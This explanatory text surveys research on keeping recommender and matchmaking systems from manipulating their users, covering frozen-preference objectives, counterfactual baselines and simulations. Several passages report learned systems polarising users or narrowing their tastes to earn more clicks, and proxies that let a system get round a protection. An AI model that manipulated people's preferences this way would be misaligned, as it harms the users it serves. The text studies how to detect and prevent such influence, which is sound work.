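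The design depends on how the designers train the predictor. If it learns from ordinary browsing histories, its predictions will include the effects of earlier posts on opinions, and the path the designers removed from the diagram will reappear in the predictor. Carey and colleagues suggest either a predictor that treats posts as independent or one trained on data in which each user saw a single post. But posts are not independent, and a single post per user yields very little data. A platform also has to infer a person's original opinions from past clicks. It can pool the clicks of similar users to get enough data, but this makes it harder to separate their original opinions from those they held after seeing the posts.

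Farquhar and colleagues classify the frozen model of opinions as a path-specific objective that holds the delicate state at a fixed value. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) uses a slightly different version with a second, imaginary user who sees "inert" posts that change nobody's preferences. The score is the number of clicks the real posts would get from someone with the imaginary user's opinions.

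### The sword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. One way to sell an expensive weapon is to match a new player against a stronger opponent who carries it, a method they trace to a patent filing. The new player loses, decides that the weapon made the difference and buys one.

The designers want to stop the matchmaking system from exploiting this mistake, so they protect the player's ranking of the weapons. They leave the player's knowledge of the game unprotected, because players are supposed to learn from their matches. In Armstrong and Gorman's graph, the choice of opponent affects purchases only through the ranking and the knowledge.

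In the first version of the example, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that is no better but costs more. New players know at the start that the two are equally good. Either match teaches them that swords are useful, but only the match against the flashy sword makes them overrate it. In the second version, the flashy weapon is a mace. It is also no better than the longsword, but players use it differently, so they learn different skills depending on which weapon they face. With invented prices of $5 for the longsword and $20 for either flashy weapon, the possible matches are:

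| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns | Ranking after the match | Player spends | Predicted spending with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords are useful | Unchanged | $5 | $5 |
| Flashy sword | Swords are useful | Overrates the flashy sword | $20 | $5 |
| Longsword (second version) | How to use a sword | Unchanged | $5 | $5 |
| Flashy mace | How to use a mace | Overrates the mace | $20 | Unknown |

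The construction works in the first version. Scoring the match against the flashy sword requires knowing what a player would spend after learning that swords are useful but keeping the original ranking. Every match against a longsword produces such a player, and those players spend $5. Both opponents therefore score $5. The system neither gains nor loses by choosing the flashy one, so the designers still need a way to break the tie, as they did for the robot that could push without losing anything.

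In the second version, the system needs to know what a player would spend who had learnt to use a mace but had kept the original ranking. No such player exists in the data, because every player who learns about the mace also comes to overrate it. Suppose the system fits a simple model:

predicted spending = $5 + *a* (if the player has learnt to use the mace) + *b* (if the player overrates the mace)

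The data determine only the sum, *a* + *b* = $15, so models with *a* = 0 and *a* = $15 both fit every match perfectly. Resetting the ranking removes *b*, and the mace match then scores $5 + *a*. If *a* is zero, the ranking accounts for all the extra spending in the model, and the construction works. If *a* is $15, knowledge stands in for the ranking, and the system pushes the mace exactly as it did before the designers intervened.

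Values between these extremes are no safer, because the mace match wins whenever *a* is above zero. A standard regression that prefers small weights would split the $15 evenly and score the mace match at $12.50, compared with $5 for the longsword match. This would halve the measured advantage of the manipulative match, but the system would still choose the same opponents.

### Combinations that seldom or never occur

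Armstrong and Gorman explain the failure in terms of mutual information, which measures how much can be inferred about one variable from the value of another. It is zero if the two are independent. In the sword version, knowledge is the same after either match, so its mutual information with the ranking is zero. In the mace version, the ranking can be inferred exactly from knowledge. If half the matches are of each kind, the two variables then share one bit, the maximum for a pair of yes-or-no variables.

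Their general argument starts with a system that has no data on rankings. It would learn that players with mace skills spend more, and would arrange for players to acquire those skills. Adding the ranking to the data and then resetting it may weaken that correlation, but isn't guaranteed to remove it. They conclude that mutual information between protected and unprotected variables will tend to undermine the method.

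This is too strong as a general rule. Suppose knowledge and ranking agree in 90% of cases, with both kinds of mismatch equally common. They still share about 0.53 bits of information, but one match in twenty produces a player with mace skills and the original ranking. A popular game would soon have thousands of such players, enough to estimate *a* and *b* separately. The method requires the necessary combination to occur often enough, a condition that statisticians call positivity or overlap. The calculation in the HIV study requires it too, since it uses the failure rate of patients on the reference drug at each level of late adherence.

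Armstrong and Gorman accept that a system with enough data and a good model could estimate the missing case, but they add that when the combination is rare, the few people in it may be unusual. An artist, for example, might ignore how powerful a weapon is, and so keep the original ranking, but buy the mace because it looks good. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what artists do. More data would make this estimate more precise without making it right for other players. Artistic taste affects both whether the ranking changes and what the player buys, which violates the assumption of independent noise.

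Experiments could help here, unlike in the case of the two invented HIV drugs. The company could teach randomly chosen players to use the mace in a tutorial, without the defeat that makes them overrate it. Or it could show some players, after the match, that the two weapons have equal statistics. Either would produce the missing combination among ordinary players. But the company would first have to suspect that knowledge was serving as a proxy for the ranking, and a real system may have thousands of possible proxies. And if learning to use the mace contributes to players overrating it, knowledge becomes a recanting witness, and these experiments may not be enough.

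The timing of the outcome also matters. In the game, players buy weapons after the match has changed their ranking, whereas people using a feed decide whether to click on a post before reading it. A click on the first post a user sees therefore largely reflects their original opinions. Training the predictor on single posts, as Carey and colleagues suggested, uses outcomes from before the feed has had much chance to change those opinions, and the game has no equivalent. But it also ignores everything users legitimately learn from earlier posts. The second part of a guitar course may attract few clicks when shown alone, even if everyone who has taken the first part wants it.

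Armstrong and Gorman note that the problem does not arise for some other counterfactuals. Armstrong's earlier work on making an agent indifferent to an event used a random future event, which shares no information with anything the agent can affect now. A designer can base a shutdown signal on such an event, but a person's opinions are connected to the rest of what they know and feel.

### Incentive and side effect

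Several of the researchers who proposed the original design agreed that a system without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it, especially when that variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They replied that the concept was meant to identify the agent's instrumental goals, not all its effects. In the 2021 version of the 2020 paper, Everitt and colleagues renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" and stated that the definition excludes side effects, even those that every optimal policy produces.

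Before Armstrong and Gorman published their example, Carey and colleagues had warned of the problem. They wrote that the absence of an incentive has practical meaning only if none of the variables act as "proxies" for one another. Otherwise, an incentive to control one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control the other. Armstrong still thought the term "side effect" understated the danger, because a system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable.

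The mace example supports Armstrong's point. When *a* is $15, the score does not respond to the player's real ranking, so by definition the system has no incentive to change that ranking. Yet it chooses the same opponents as a system that aims to mislead players. Farquhar and colleagues rely on stability to make their method safe. A stable state can withstand random influence, but this influence isn't random, because the predictor learnt from purchases that players made when they overrated the mace. It therefore gives higher scores to whatever accompanied that mistake.

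Carey's thesis gives another reason not to rely too heavily on the distinction. Its example is Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole algorithm, its reward depends on how it changes the next state of the world, so it has an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, its utility is that estimate, and any change to the next state counts as a side effect. Both descriptions are of the same machine behaving the same way. Carey, who credits the example to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, concludes that harmful influence may be "finely-tuned" to the objective even when the diagram shows no incentive.

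To cover such cases, Carey defines an impact incentive. A system has an impact incentive on a variable, relative to a baseline policy, if every optimal policy can move that variable more than a chosen distance from the value it would have had under the baseline. The reason for the movement doesn't matter. A graph allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision. In the redesigned recommender, the posts affect both the user's opinions and the predicted clicks, so the graph that rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions still allows an impact incentive. Designers could add an impact measure, but the system would then have an instrumental control incentive to keep opinions close to the baseline.

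### Planning in an altered world

Koen Holtman, who had developed a similar design for agents that take many actions, assessed this one more favourably. His *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that finds the best action in a deliberately false model of the world, then takes that action in the real world. Holtman uses this approach to design an emergency stop button and a terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function, with less incentive for the agent to manipulate them. The recommender with frozen opinions is such an agent, since it plans for a world in which posts cannot change what users think.

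Holtman showed the benefit with a feed that suggests five posts in a row. Users who don't click on a suggestion leave the site. They click on a post about cats half the time and on a first post about pandas 40% of the time, but anyone who reads about pandas becomes so interested that they click on every panda post after that. The expected numbers of clicks follow from these rates:

| Five suggestions | With opinions free to change | With the original opinions |
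|---|---|---|
| All cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A feed that maximises real clicks suggests pandas, which gives a worse first result but turns users into panda enthusiasts. A feed that maximises clicks calculated with users' opinions frozen suggests cats, because changing those opinions no longer raises its score. It gets about half as many real clicks.

The design cannot prevent changes in opinion if every post available to the feed causes them, and Holtman accepts that this could still produce a vicious circle. Holtman therefore prefers to say that the method "suppresses" an incentive instead of removing it. Closing one path eliminates what Holtman calls a direct incentive but may leave indirect incentives that work through other paths.

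Holtman also redrew the matchmaking graph. The new version has an arrow linking knowledge and ranking, and it restores a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases. The direct arrow belongs there because an opponent might, for instance, steal everything a player owns, forcing the player to buy replacements.

The direct arrow also weakens the sword version of Armstrong and Gorman's example, which works only because the original graph assumes that the opponent affects purchases solely through knowledge and ranking. If the predictor takes the choice of opponent as an input, it can attribute the extra $15 directly to the match against the opponent with the flashy sword. The data can't rule this out, because no player in it faced that opponent and kept the original ranking.

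Holtman's remedy for the mace is to protect knowledge as well, so that the system plans as if the match could change neither variable. This closes the route through *a*, and designers can do the same for any other variable they find on the remaining arrow. But each added protection also removes legitimate ways to earn money, such as helping players discover a style of play they enjoy. Holtman observed that designers who kept adding protections would gradually remove the system's ability to increase purchases at all, and that they could get the same result more easily by choosing opponents at random.

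Holtman's reply thus shows that the frozen model can remove a reason to manipulate people when its predictions are right. It doesn't show how a designer could tell whether those predictions are right for combinations that never occur, which leaves that part of the objection unanswered. Farquhar and colleagues connect the objection to stability and suggest measuring the mutual information between the delicate state and the utility. In the mace example, with the $15 split evenly, this measure would indicate a problem, because the score is $12.50 whenever players end up overrating the mace and $5 whenever they don't. But it would have the same value if learning to use a mace really did make players willing to spend another $7.50, which the designers had decided to allow. Farquhar and colleagues left the study of such side effects to future work. Two years later, Carey still described it as an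 "open question" when a protected variable will withstand unintended influence.

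## A simulated recommender under several baselines

The matchmaking example is small enough to work out by hand. Farquhar and colleagues also tested the path-specific objective on simulated users whose tastes change, to see what happens when recommenders learn over thousands of steps. The simulation comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020).

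Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it receives. A recommender can cause it by changing who uses the service or what those people like. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning reduces crashes, but a recommender that makes its users easier to predict has changed the task it was supposed to solve.

### How selection reveals an incentive

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present and incentives that are revealed. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, but it is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent. A recommender that learns only from the immediate click gets no credit for later clicks, so its incentive to change people's tastes normally stays hidden. They worried that changing the training method could reveal this incentive, even if the reward stayed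 the same.

They studied population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Even if each learner is trained to maximize only its next reward, the selection step compares results after a whole interval, by which time a learner's earlier influence has raised its later rewards.

Their simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

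| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present reward by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that maximizes only its present reward should defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. With population-based training and a large population, learners often cooperated, even though each learner's own update rule still left out future rewards.

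Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without selection. They ran Q-learning with no weight on future rewards, from a starting point that made cooperation easier to learn, and it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so cooperation usually earned 0 and defection usually earned −0.5. The two combinations of last and current move that favour defection were rare.

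These tests are also relevant to MONA. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states, but the proof covers only the agent's own training objective. If developers then chose among several MONA agents by their long-run results, they could favour agents that happened to influence later states.

### The simulated users

The recommender simulation has 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 copies of the environment. At each of 2,000 steps, the program draws 10 users, with loyal types more likely to appear. A small neural network chooses an article for each user, who clicks with a probability equal to their interest in that type of article. A click makes users of that type more loyal. Seeing an article makes them more interested in that type of article, whether or not they click. Every 10 steps, the program selects among the recommenders. Farquhar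 and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

In the original simulation, each article adds 0.003 to the user's interest in its topic. The program then rescales all the user's interests so that their squares sum to 1. A hypothetical user might have only two interests, 0.8 for cats and 0.6 for pandas. An article about cats raises the first to 0.803, and rescaling changes the two values to about 0.801 and 0.599, so the article also slightly reduces the user's interest in pandas.

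The rescaling also lets a recommender get more clicks from users with narrow tastes. A user who likes ten topics equally has an interest of 0.32 in each, so they click on about one article in three, whatever the recommender shows. A user with a single interest clicks on every article about it. A recommender that narrows its users' tastes can therefore triple its clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may properly earn loyalty by being good. Krueger and colleagues were more concerned about loyalty, because a recommender can also raise its accuracy by driving away the people it finds hard to predict. In their runs, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. A score that protects only interests leaves the recommender with an incentive to drive those people away.

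### Rules for filling in the protected state

The path-specific objective needs a value for what users' interests would have been. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to supply it and show ordinary training as a fourth case:

| Rule | Value filled in | In the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What the protected state would become under a trusted default policy | Interests after uniformly random recommendations |
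| State baseline | What a rule for the state's development predicts | Each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular with them at each step |
| Fixed state | A recorded earlier value | Interests at the start of training |
| Ordinary training | What the agent's own policy produces | Actual interests |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it needs a simulator good enough to show how the whole system would have developed under another policy. A state baseline needs only knowledge of how the protected state tends to change. Freezing the state is the easiest option, and it suits states that would have changed little anyway.

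In this experiment, the filled-in interests affect only the selection step. Each network still learns from its users by gradient descent. Every ten steps, the program calculates how well each recommender would have done with the filled-in interests and copies the ones that would have done best. The correction therefore applies at the point where Krueger and colleagues had found that the incentive appears.

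The incentive returns if the filled-in value depends, even indirectly, on the action being scored. This can happen when the value is updated partway through the period that a score covers. A single selection score covers ten steps of recommendations. If the designers froze interests at the start but updated the frozen copy halfway through, the first five recommendations would affect the interests used to score the last five. The robot's designers could safely update the person's position at every decision because each decision had its own score.

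If a company re-estimates its state baseline every month from its recommender's user histories, this month's recommendations help determine next month's baseline. *Discovering Agents* (2022) examines this problem in the earlier design that predicts clicks from a user's original opinions. It adds a second kind of node to the diagram, representing the rule behind each variable, and concludes that the graphical criterion is reliable only if no arrows enter these rule nodes, except those for decisions. Whether the click predictor meets that condition depends on how the designers obtained the predictor. The paper lists path-specific objectives among the applications that its example calls into question.

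A separate, technical reason to keep the baseline independent of the agent's current policy is that the usual convergence proofs for learning algorithms assume a fixed target. If the baseline changes with the policy, the target changes during training.

### Less drift at similar accuracy

All three rules slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed about as fast as before. No rule added more than 15% to the training time.

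The result for accuracy matters because a method could appear to protect users just by recommending badly. Accurate recommenders change tastes faster, since they repeatedly show each user the same favourite topics and each showing strengthens the preference. Krueger and colleagues accounted for this in the original study by comparing recommenders at the same accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than training without selection below about 60% accuracy, and more shift above it. In the later experiment the accuracies were similar, so poor recommendations are unlikely to explain the slower drift.

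The result for loyalty is evidence that the method is selective. A general brake on learning would probably have slowed changes in loyalty too.

However, drift is only a rough measure of harm. Unlike in the robot example, Farquhar and colleagues had no corrected reward to check against because, as they acknowledge, they do not know how a recommender ought to affect people's preferences. Real users might have welcomed some of the drift that the method prevented.

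### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves every learner to another copy of the environment at each step. If a learner improves its environment for the future, a different learner then gets the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners, except in a population of ten with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

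Context swapping worked much less well in the recommender. Krueger and colleagues found that it made no clear difference to the shift when they combined it with population-based training. They had expected trouble because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

Farquhar and colleagues found that context swapping slowed drift at first and increased it later, so a short trial would have made it look successful. Constant moves between environments slow down learning, and an inaccurate recommender does not show users the same topics often enough to change those users quickly. But the variety also acts as regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the peculiarities of one group of users. Accuracy eventually improves, and drift increases with it.

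Farquhar and colleagues interpret context swapping as a restricted policy baseline, since a recommender meets users whose tastes other recommenders have shaped. It falls short of a full baseline in two ways. First, with 20 copies, a recommender that moves on at every step returns to the same users every 20 steps, or 100 times in a run of 2,000 steps, so its incentive to influence them is weaker but not gone. Second, each copy keeps its own history, whereas a full baseline starts afresh from the circumstances of the decision being scored.

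### Drift without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a recommender that chose articles at random and learned nothing. Users' interests still drifted. The recommender had no incentive to change anyone, so the drift came entirely from how the simulated users respond to what they see.

The update rule explains both this drift and why accurate recommenders cause more of it. If every article is about the same topic, all the additions to a user's interests point the same way. If articles are spread evenly over ten topics, the average addition, and so the pull on the user's tastes, is only about a third as large (1/√10). A single repeated topic pushes users towards caring about nothing else, while random articles push them towards liking everything equally, so that someone with a passion for chess gradually loses it.

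This makes random recommendations harder to use as a baseline. If they were simulated for long enough from the start of training, users would end up with almost equal interest in all ten topics, and a score based on such users would be nearly the same for good and bad recommendations.

These users' interests are not stable in the sense used for the robot, because ordinary behaviour changes them even when nobody is trying to. The path-specific objective removes the extra drift that comes from selecting for influence, but it can't remove the drift that comes from showing people what they like. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is not enough to make such an environment safe.

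*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) responds to this kind of problem by defining incentives to influence people more broadly. Under its definition, an agent has such an incentive if its objective favours influence given how the environment really works, even if the agent could not have known this during training. An agent can therefore have the incentive even when its training model contains no path through the person.

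How much people drift may also depend on how they respond to the service. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a platform with a fixed recommendation policy. When simulated users kept consuming at a constant rate, the spread of their opinions came to resemble the spread of the recommendations. Users who steadily cut their consumption kept roughly the opinions they started with, and users who adjusted their consumption as they went ended up closer to their original opinions than to the recommendations. The platform earned most from the users who never cut back.

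### Polarising users to please them later

In the Krueger simulation, every recommendation changes the user. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulates a news feed in which only some recommendations have an effect. The feed shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Each right-wing article makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%, and the same holds in reverse for right-wing users.

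If this user's tastes never changed, showing them only left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing articles are enough to bring the user to the limit, the feed gets about 10 × 0.1 = 1 click from those ten and 20 × 0.75 = 15 from the left-wing articles that follow, or about 16 in total.

A Q-learning recommender learned this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side, and the second half showing articles the user now liked even more. It did the same to users it had not been trained on. It showed centrist articles to centrists, who cannot become polarised in the simulation.

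The manipulation added little reward. A simple rule that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source earned a similar reward, yet the Q-learner learned the manipulative policy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. A platform therefore can't assume that its recommender won't manipulate users just because manipulation adds little reward.

They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it chooses differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. Training with the user's preferences frozen approximates that world. They did not train such a recommender, but the rules of their simulation suggest that it would do well. With the left-wing user's click rate held at 40%, showing right-wing articles would only lose clicks, so the recommender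 would show few of them once it had identified the user's politics. Since nothing else in the simulation polarises people, removing the incentive to show those articles would remove most of the polarisation. The method therefore looks much better here than it did with users who grow fonder of everything they see.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) extended this work to deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, and to a different model of belief, in which political views lie on a scale from −1 to 1. A user's view moves toward articles close to it and away from distant ones, and both effects grow as the user clicks more. Users leave if they find too little to click on.

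Random recommendations barely changed beliefs in this model, partly because every user had left by step 80. A hand-written rule tried out the different kinds of article and then kept showing the most-clicked kind. Its click rate was 61%, and its users' beliefs clustered in seven narrow bands. The deep Q-learner, which was rewarded for clicks and penalised when users left, had a click rate of 60%. Its users' beliefs clustered around two peaks, near −0.5 and 0.25, although the average change was small. The hand-written rule does no planning, so it is another example of a system influencing beliefs without aiming to.

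The two simulations disagree about random recommendations because their designers made different assumptions about people, and neither set was fitted to real users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds that the literature on feedback loops in recommenders is fragmented, and that many simulations either never retrain the recommender or cover only a few algorithms. Farquhar and colleagues do retrain theirs throughout their experiment, but they test one small network on one kind of user. Their experiment appears to have no published replication.

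Kasirzadeh and Evans also have a practical objection to freezing a user's preferences. Suppose someone becomes interested in politics for reasons unconnected with the feed. A recommender that relies on their old preferences will keep showing them little political content, however often they click on it. To serve this person well, the designers would have to update the preferences for changes that would have happened anyway, but not for changes the recommender caused.

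## Estimating how preferences would have changed without the recommender

In the last section's simulations, programmers could compute how users' interests would have developed under the default because they had written the rules for how users change. A real platform has to estimate this from click records.

### Learning how preferences change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed a method for estimating how users' preferences would have changed without the recommender in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They wanted platforms to predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it.

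In their model, a user's preferences give a value to every possible item. At each step the recommender shows a selection of items and the user picks one. The user's internal state, which includes the preferences and anything else that affects later behaviour, then changes in some unknown way. The platform records the selections and the picks, but not the preferences.

To get from picks to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a rule for how people choose:

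chance of picking an item ∝ its share of the selection × exp(β × its value to the user)

The number β measures how consistently people pick what they value. It is hard to avoid making some assumption about this, because otherwise we cannot tell from the records whether a user mildly prefers cats and nearly always acts on it, or loves cats but often clicks at random.

The method then trains a neural network in three steps:

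1. The network reads a user's past selections and picks, and outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences.
2. The choice rule turns this distribution into a prediction of the next pick.
3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the picks that users made.

To predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, a program lets the recommender offer a selection, uses the network to simulate a pick, adds both to the history and repeats. The prediction is the average of many such runs.

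These runs start from users whom the old recommender has already changed. A path-specific objective requires an estimate of how a user would have developed under a different recommender from the start. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One infers a user's probable initial preferences from their later picks, and the other predicts how those preferences would have changed under the alternative recommender.

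### Safe shifts

A forecast of how people will change does not show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few kinds of change they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat a large departure from these as a warning, without trying to define bad changes. Because the list is incomplete, the method will also penalise some harmless changes.

They propose two safe shifts. The first, which they consider very crude, is no change from the user's initial preferences. The second, the natural preference shift, is the change that would occur if the user saw random selections. Ideally, the comparison would be with a user who can reach and absorb all the available content and has full control over how their own preferences develop, but nobody can observe such a user. The random feed stands in for this ideal because it at least removes the recommender's influence.

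The distance from a safe shift depends on what the user picks:

distance = sum over steps of (value of the pick to the actual user − value of the same pick to the user after the safe shift)

Suppose a recommender has turned someone into a panda enthusiast who values a panda video at 0.9, but they would have valued it at 0.2 after a random feed. If they pick that video, it adds 0.7 to the distance. A change of taste adds nothing if it doesn't change how much they value anything they pick.

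To train a recommender, Carroll and colleagues start with the value of its picks to the actual user and subtract a weighted penalty for each of the two distances. Each distance also includes that value, so the score simplifies to a weighted sum of how the same picks would be valued by the actual user, by the user as they were at the start, and by the user as they would have been after a random feed. With both penalty weights set to one third, as in the experiments, the three valuations count equally.

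The third valuation resembles a path-specific objective with a random feed as the default. But the influenced user still makes the picks, and the other preferences are only used to value those picks afterwards. The recommender can therefore still score higher by influencing people to pick things their uninfluenced selves would have valued. The first valuation also still rewards any influence that raises engagement.

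### What the simulations found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a user values an item most when the two directions match. Users' preferences start near 130° and drift towards ones that would make them happier with the feed they expect. Users choose items more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they note that it may not do so in every real setting.

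Under the random feed, users stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained on long-term engagement drove them the other way and gathered them in one place. A myopic one, trained only on the next pick, had the same effect more weakly. When the researchers gave training and evaluation full access to the users' true dynamics, they obtained these totals:

| Recommender | Value to the actual user | Value to the initial user | Value to the user after a random feed | Sum |
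|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had no value under their initial preferences. With the penalty, users' choices had more value under their initial preferences than under their actual ones. The penalty also cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company that depends on engagement may disagree. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained on the sum it reports.

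A real platform would have only the learned model. A penalised long-term recommender trained entirely on users simulated by that model still reached a true sum of 15.52, while an unpenalised one reached 3.36. The model's estimates were least accurate for the manipulative recommenders. For the unpenalised long-term recommender in the table, the model's estimate of the value to the user after a random feed was 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The estimates still ranked this recommender below the penalised one, so a platform could have used them to choose between the two, but not to measure how far the worse one had shifted its users' preferences.

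The records also suited the task because about two in five of the selections were the same even mix that the random feed shows, so the network had been trained on much of what it later had to predict. Few commercial platforms show their users anything like a random feed that often.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

Carroll and a partly different group of colleagues generalised the idea in 2024. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models a person whose judgement of an AI system's actions changes over time, sometimes because of those actions. A cognitive state is everything about the person that affects these judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that the person would go through under an inaction policy, in which the system always does nothing. Two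 definitions build on it:

- A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution over these sequences.
- An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

The second definition resembles Carey's impact incentive, with inaction as the baseline and any difference from it counted. For example, a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible has no instrumental control incentive on the person's state. But if random behaviour changes people, every optimal policy changes them, so under this definition the objective creates an incentive for influence.

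The paper compares eight objectives for people who change. One of them, which it traces to both Farquhar and colleagues and the 2022 work on safe shifts, judges each action through the cognitive states that the person would have had under inaction:

score = sum over steps and cognitive states of P(state at that step under inaction) × reward for the action as judged in that state

This works well for Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if a recommender showed him some. His reaction to the first showing scores −100, and his reaction to each later one scores +100. A system that adds up these reactions as they happen has a total of zero after two showings and a positive total from the third onward. Bob would have kept his dislike if the recommender had done nothing, so every showing is bad by the natural standard, and a system using that standard shows him none.

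Judging outcomes by the preferences a person would have under inaction works badly in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would hate being one. Under inaction he keeps the ambition, so the objective favours an AI assistant that pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by his own later judgement he loses 10 at every step. The assistant has no incentive to change what Derek wants. It harms him because the objective excludes its influence on his preferences, and therefore excludes his later objections too.

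If the designers restarted the comparison from Derek's actual state at each decision, as the robot's designers did with the person on the path, his new dislike of poetry would count from the next decision on. But the effects of past influence would also become part of the baseline.

### Trying not to influence people, and not trying to influence them

Carey and colleagues, who contrasted impact measures with path-specific objectives, cite the 2022 method as an example of both. Which one it resembles depends on its two penalty weights. When they are small, the score is mostly engagement, reduced when the user departs from the safe shifts, as in an impact measure. When they add up to 1, the value to the actual user cancels out, leaving only the valuations by the safe preferences, and the score is close to a path-specific objective.

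The two approaches disagree about the three articles in the invented feed. Suppose an impact measure subtracts 0.3 times the extra share of readers that an article agitates, compared with the calm one:

| Article | Clicks per showing | Extra share agitated | Score with impact penalty | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Outraged | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
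| Eyewitness report | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The impact measure selects the calm article. The path-specific objective selects the eyewitness report, which agitates the most people.

A drawback of this protection is that the penalty rewards the system for keeping people near the baseline. Suppose a reader of the eyewitness report starts to follow local politics, which they would not have done after the calm article. The system can reduce its penalty by hiding political stories until the interest fades. If the baseline were the reader's initial preferences, the system would gain by suppressing even interests the reader picked up elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a recommender that actively keeps people's preferences static, which is one reason they combine several valuations.

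A path-specific objective avoids this problem, but in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help with echo chambers and similar feedback loops. Two readers in ten are agitated even after the calm article. If the feed can recognise them, outrage has the higher path-specific score for them, 0.60 to 0.50, every time they open the app. The objective does not reward the feed for making these people angry or for letting them calm down. Ward and colleagues suggest combining the objective with other methods, though adding an impact measure would bring back some of the incentive to control people.

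### When the baseline favours outrage

In the original feed with two articles, let *q* be the share of readers whom the designers count as agitated under the default. The path-specific scores are then:

- calm article: 0.30 + 0.20*q*
- outraged article: 0.20 + 0.40*q*

Both equal 0.40 when *q* is 0.5. The calm article ranks higher when *q* is below 0.5, and the outraged article ranks higher when *q* is above it. *q* is 0.2 if the calm article is the default and 0.7 if the outraged article is, which is why the choice of default reversed the ranking when the example first came up.

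The estimate of *q* does not have to be precise. If the true value is 0.2, the designers can overestimate it by almost 0.3 without changing the choice. The greater danger is that a default that looks reasonable puts *q* on the wrong side of 0.5. If the designers use a random feed and a share *p* of the available articles is outraged, *q* is 0.2 + 0.5*p*, which exceeds 0.5 once more than 60% of the articles are outraged. If publishers have spent years writing for a feed that rewarded outrage, more than 60% of a random sample of their work may well be outraged.

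A population that is already agitated has the same effect. If an election campaign leaves six readers in ten agitated whatever they read, the calm article scores 0.42 and the outraged one 0.44. This result is arguably acceptable, because these readers would be agitated anyway and the outraged article's score gains nothing from agitation that the article caused. But the calculation takes *q* as given, even if an earlier version of the same feed produced it.

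### The person nobody observes

As with the HIV patients, nobody can observe the same person under both alternatives. More data on behaviour may not help, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, different beliefs about a person's preferences can predict exactly the same picks. In their simulation, restricting the form of the network's output was enough to get good estimates, but the simulated preferences suited that form.

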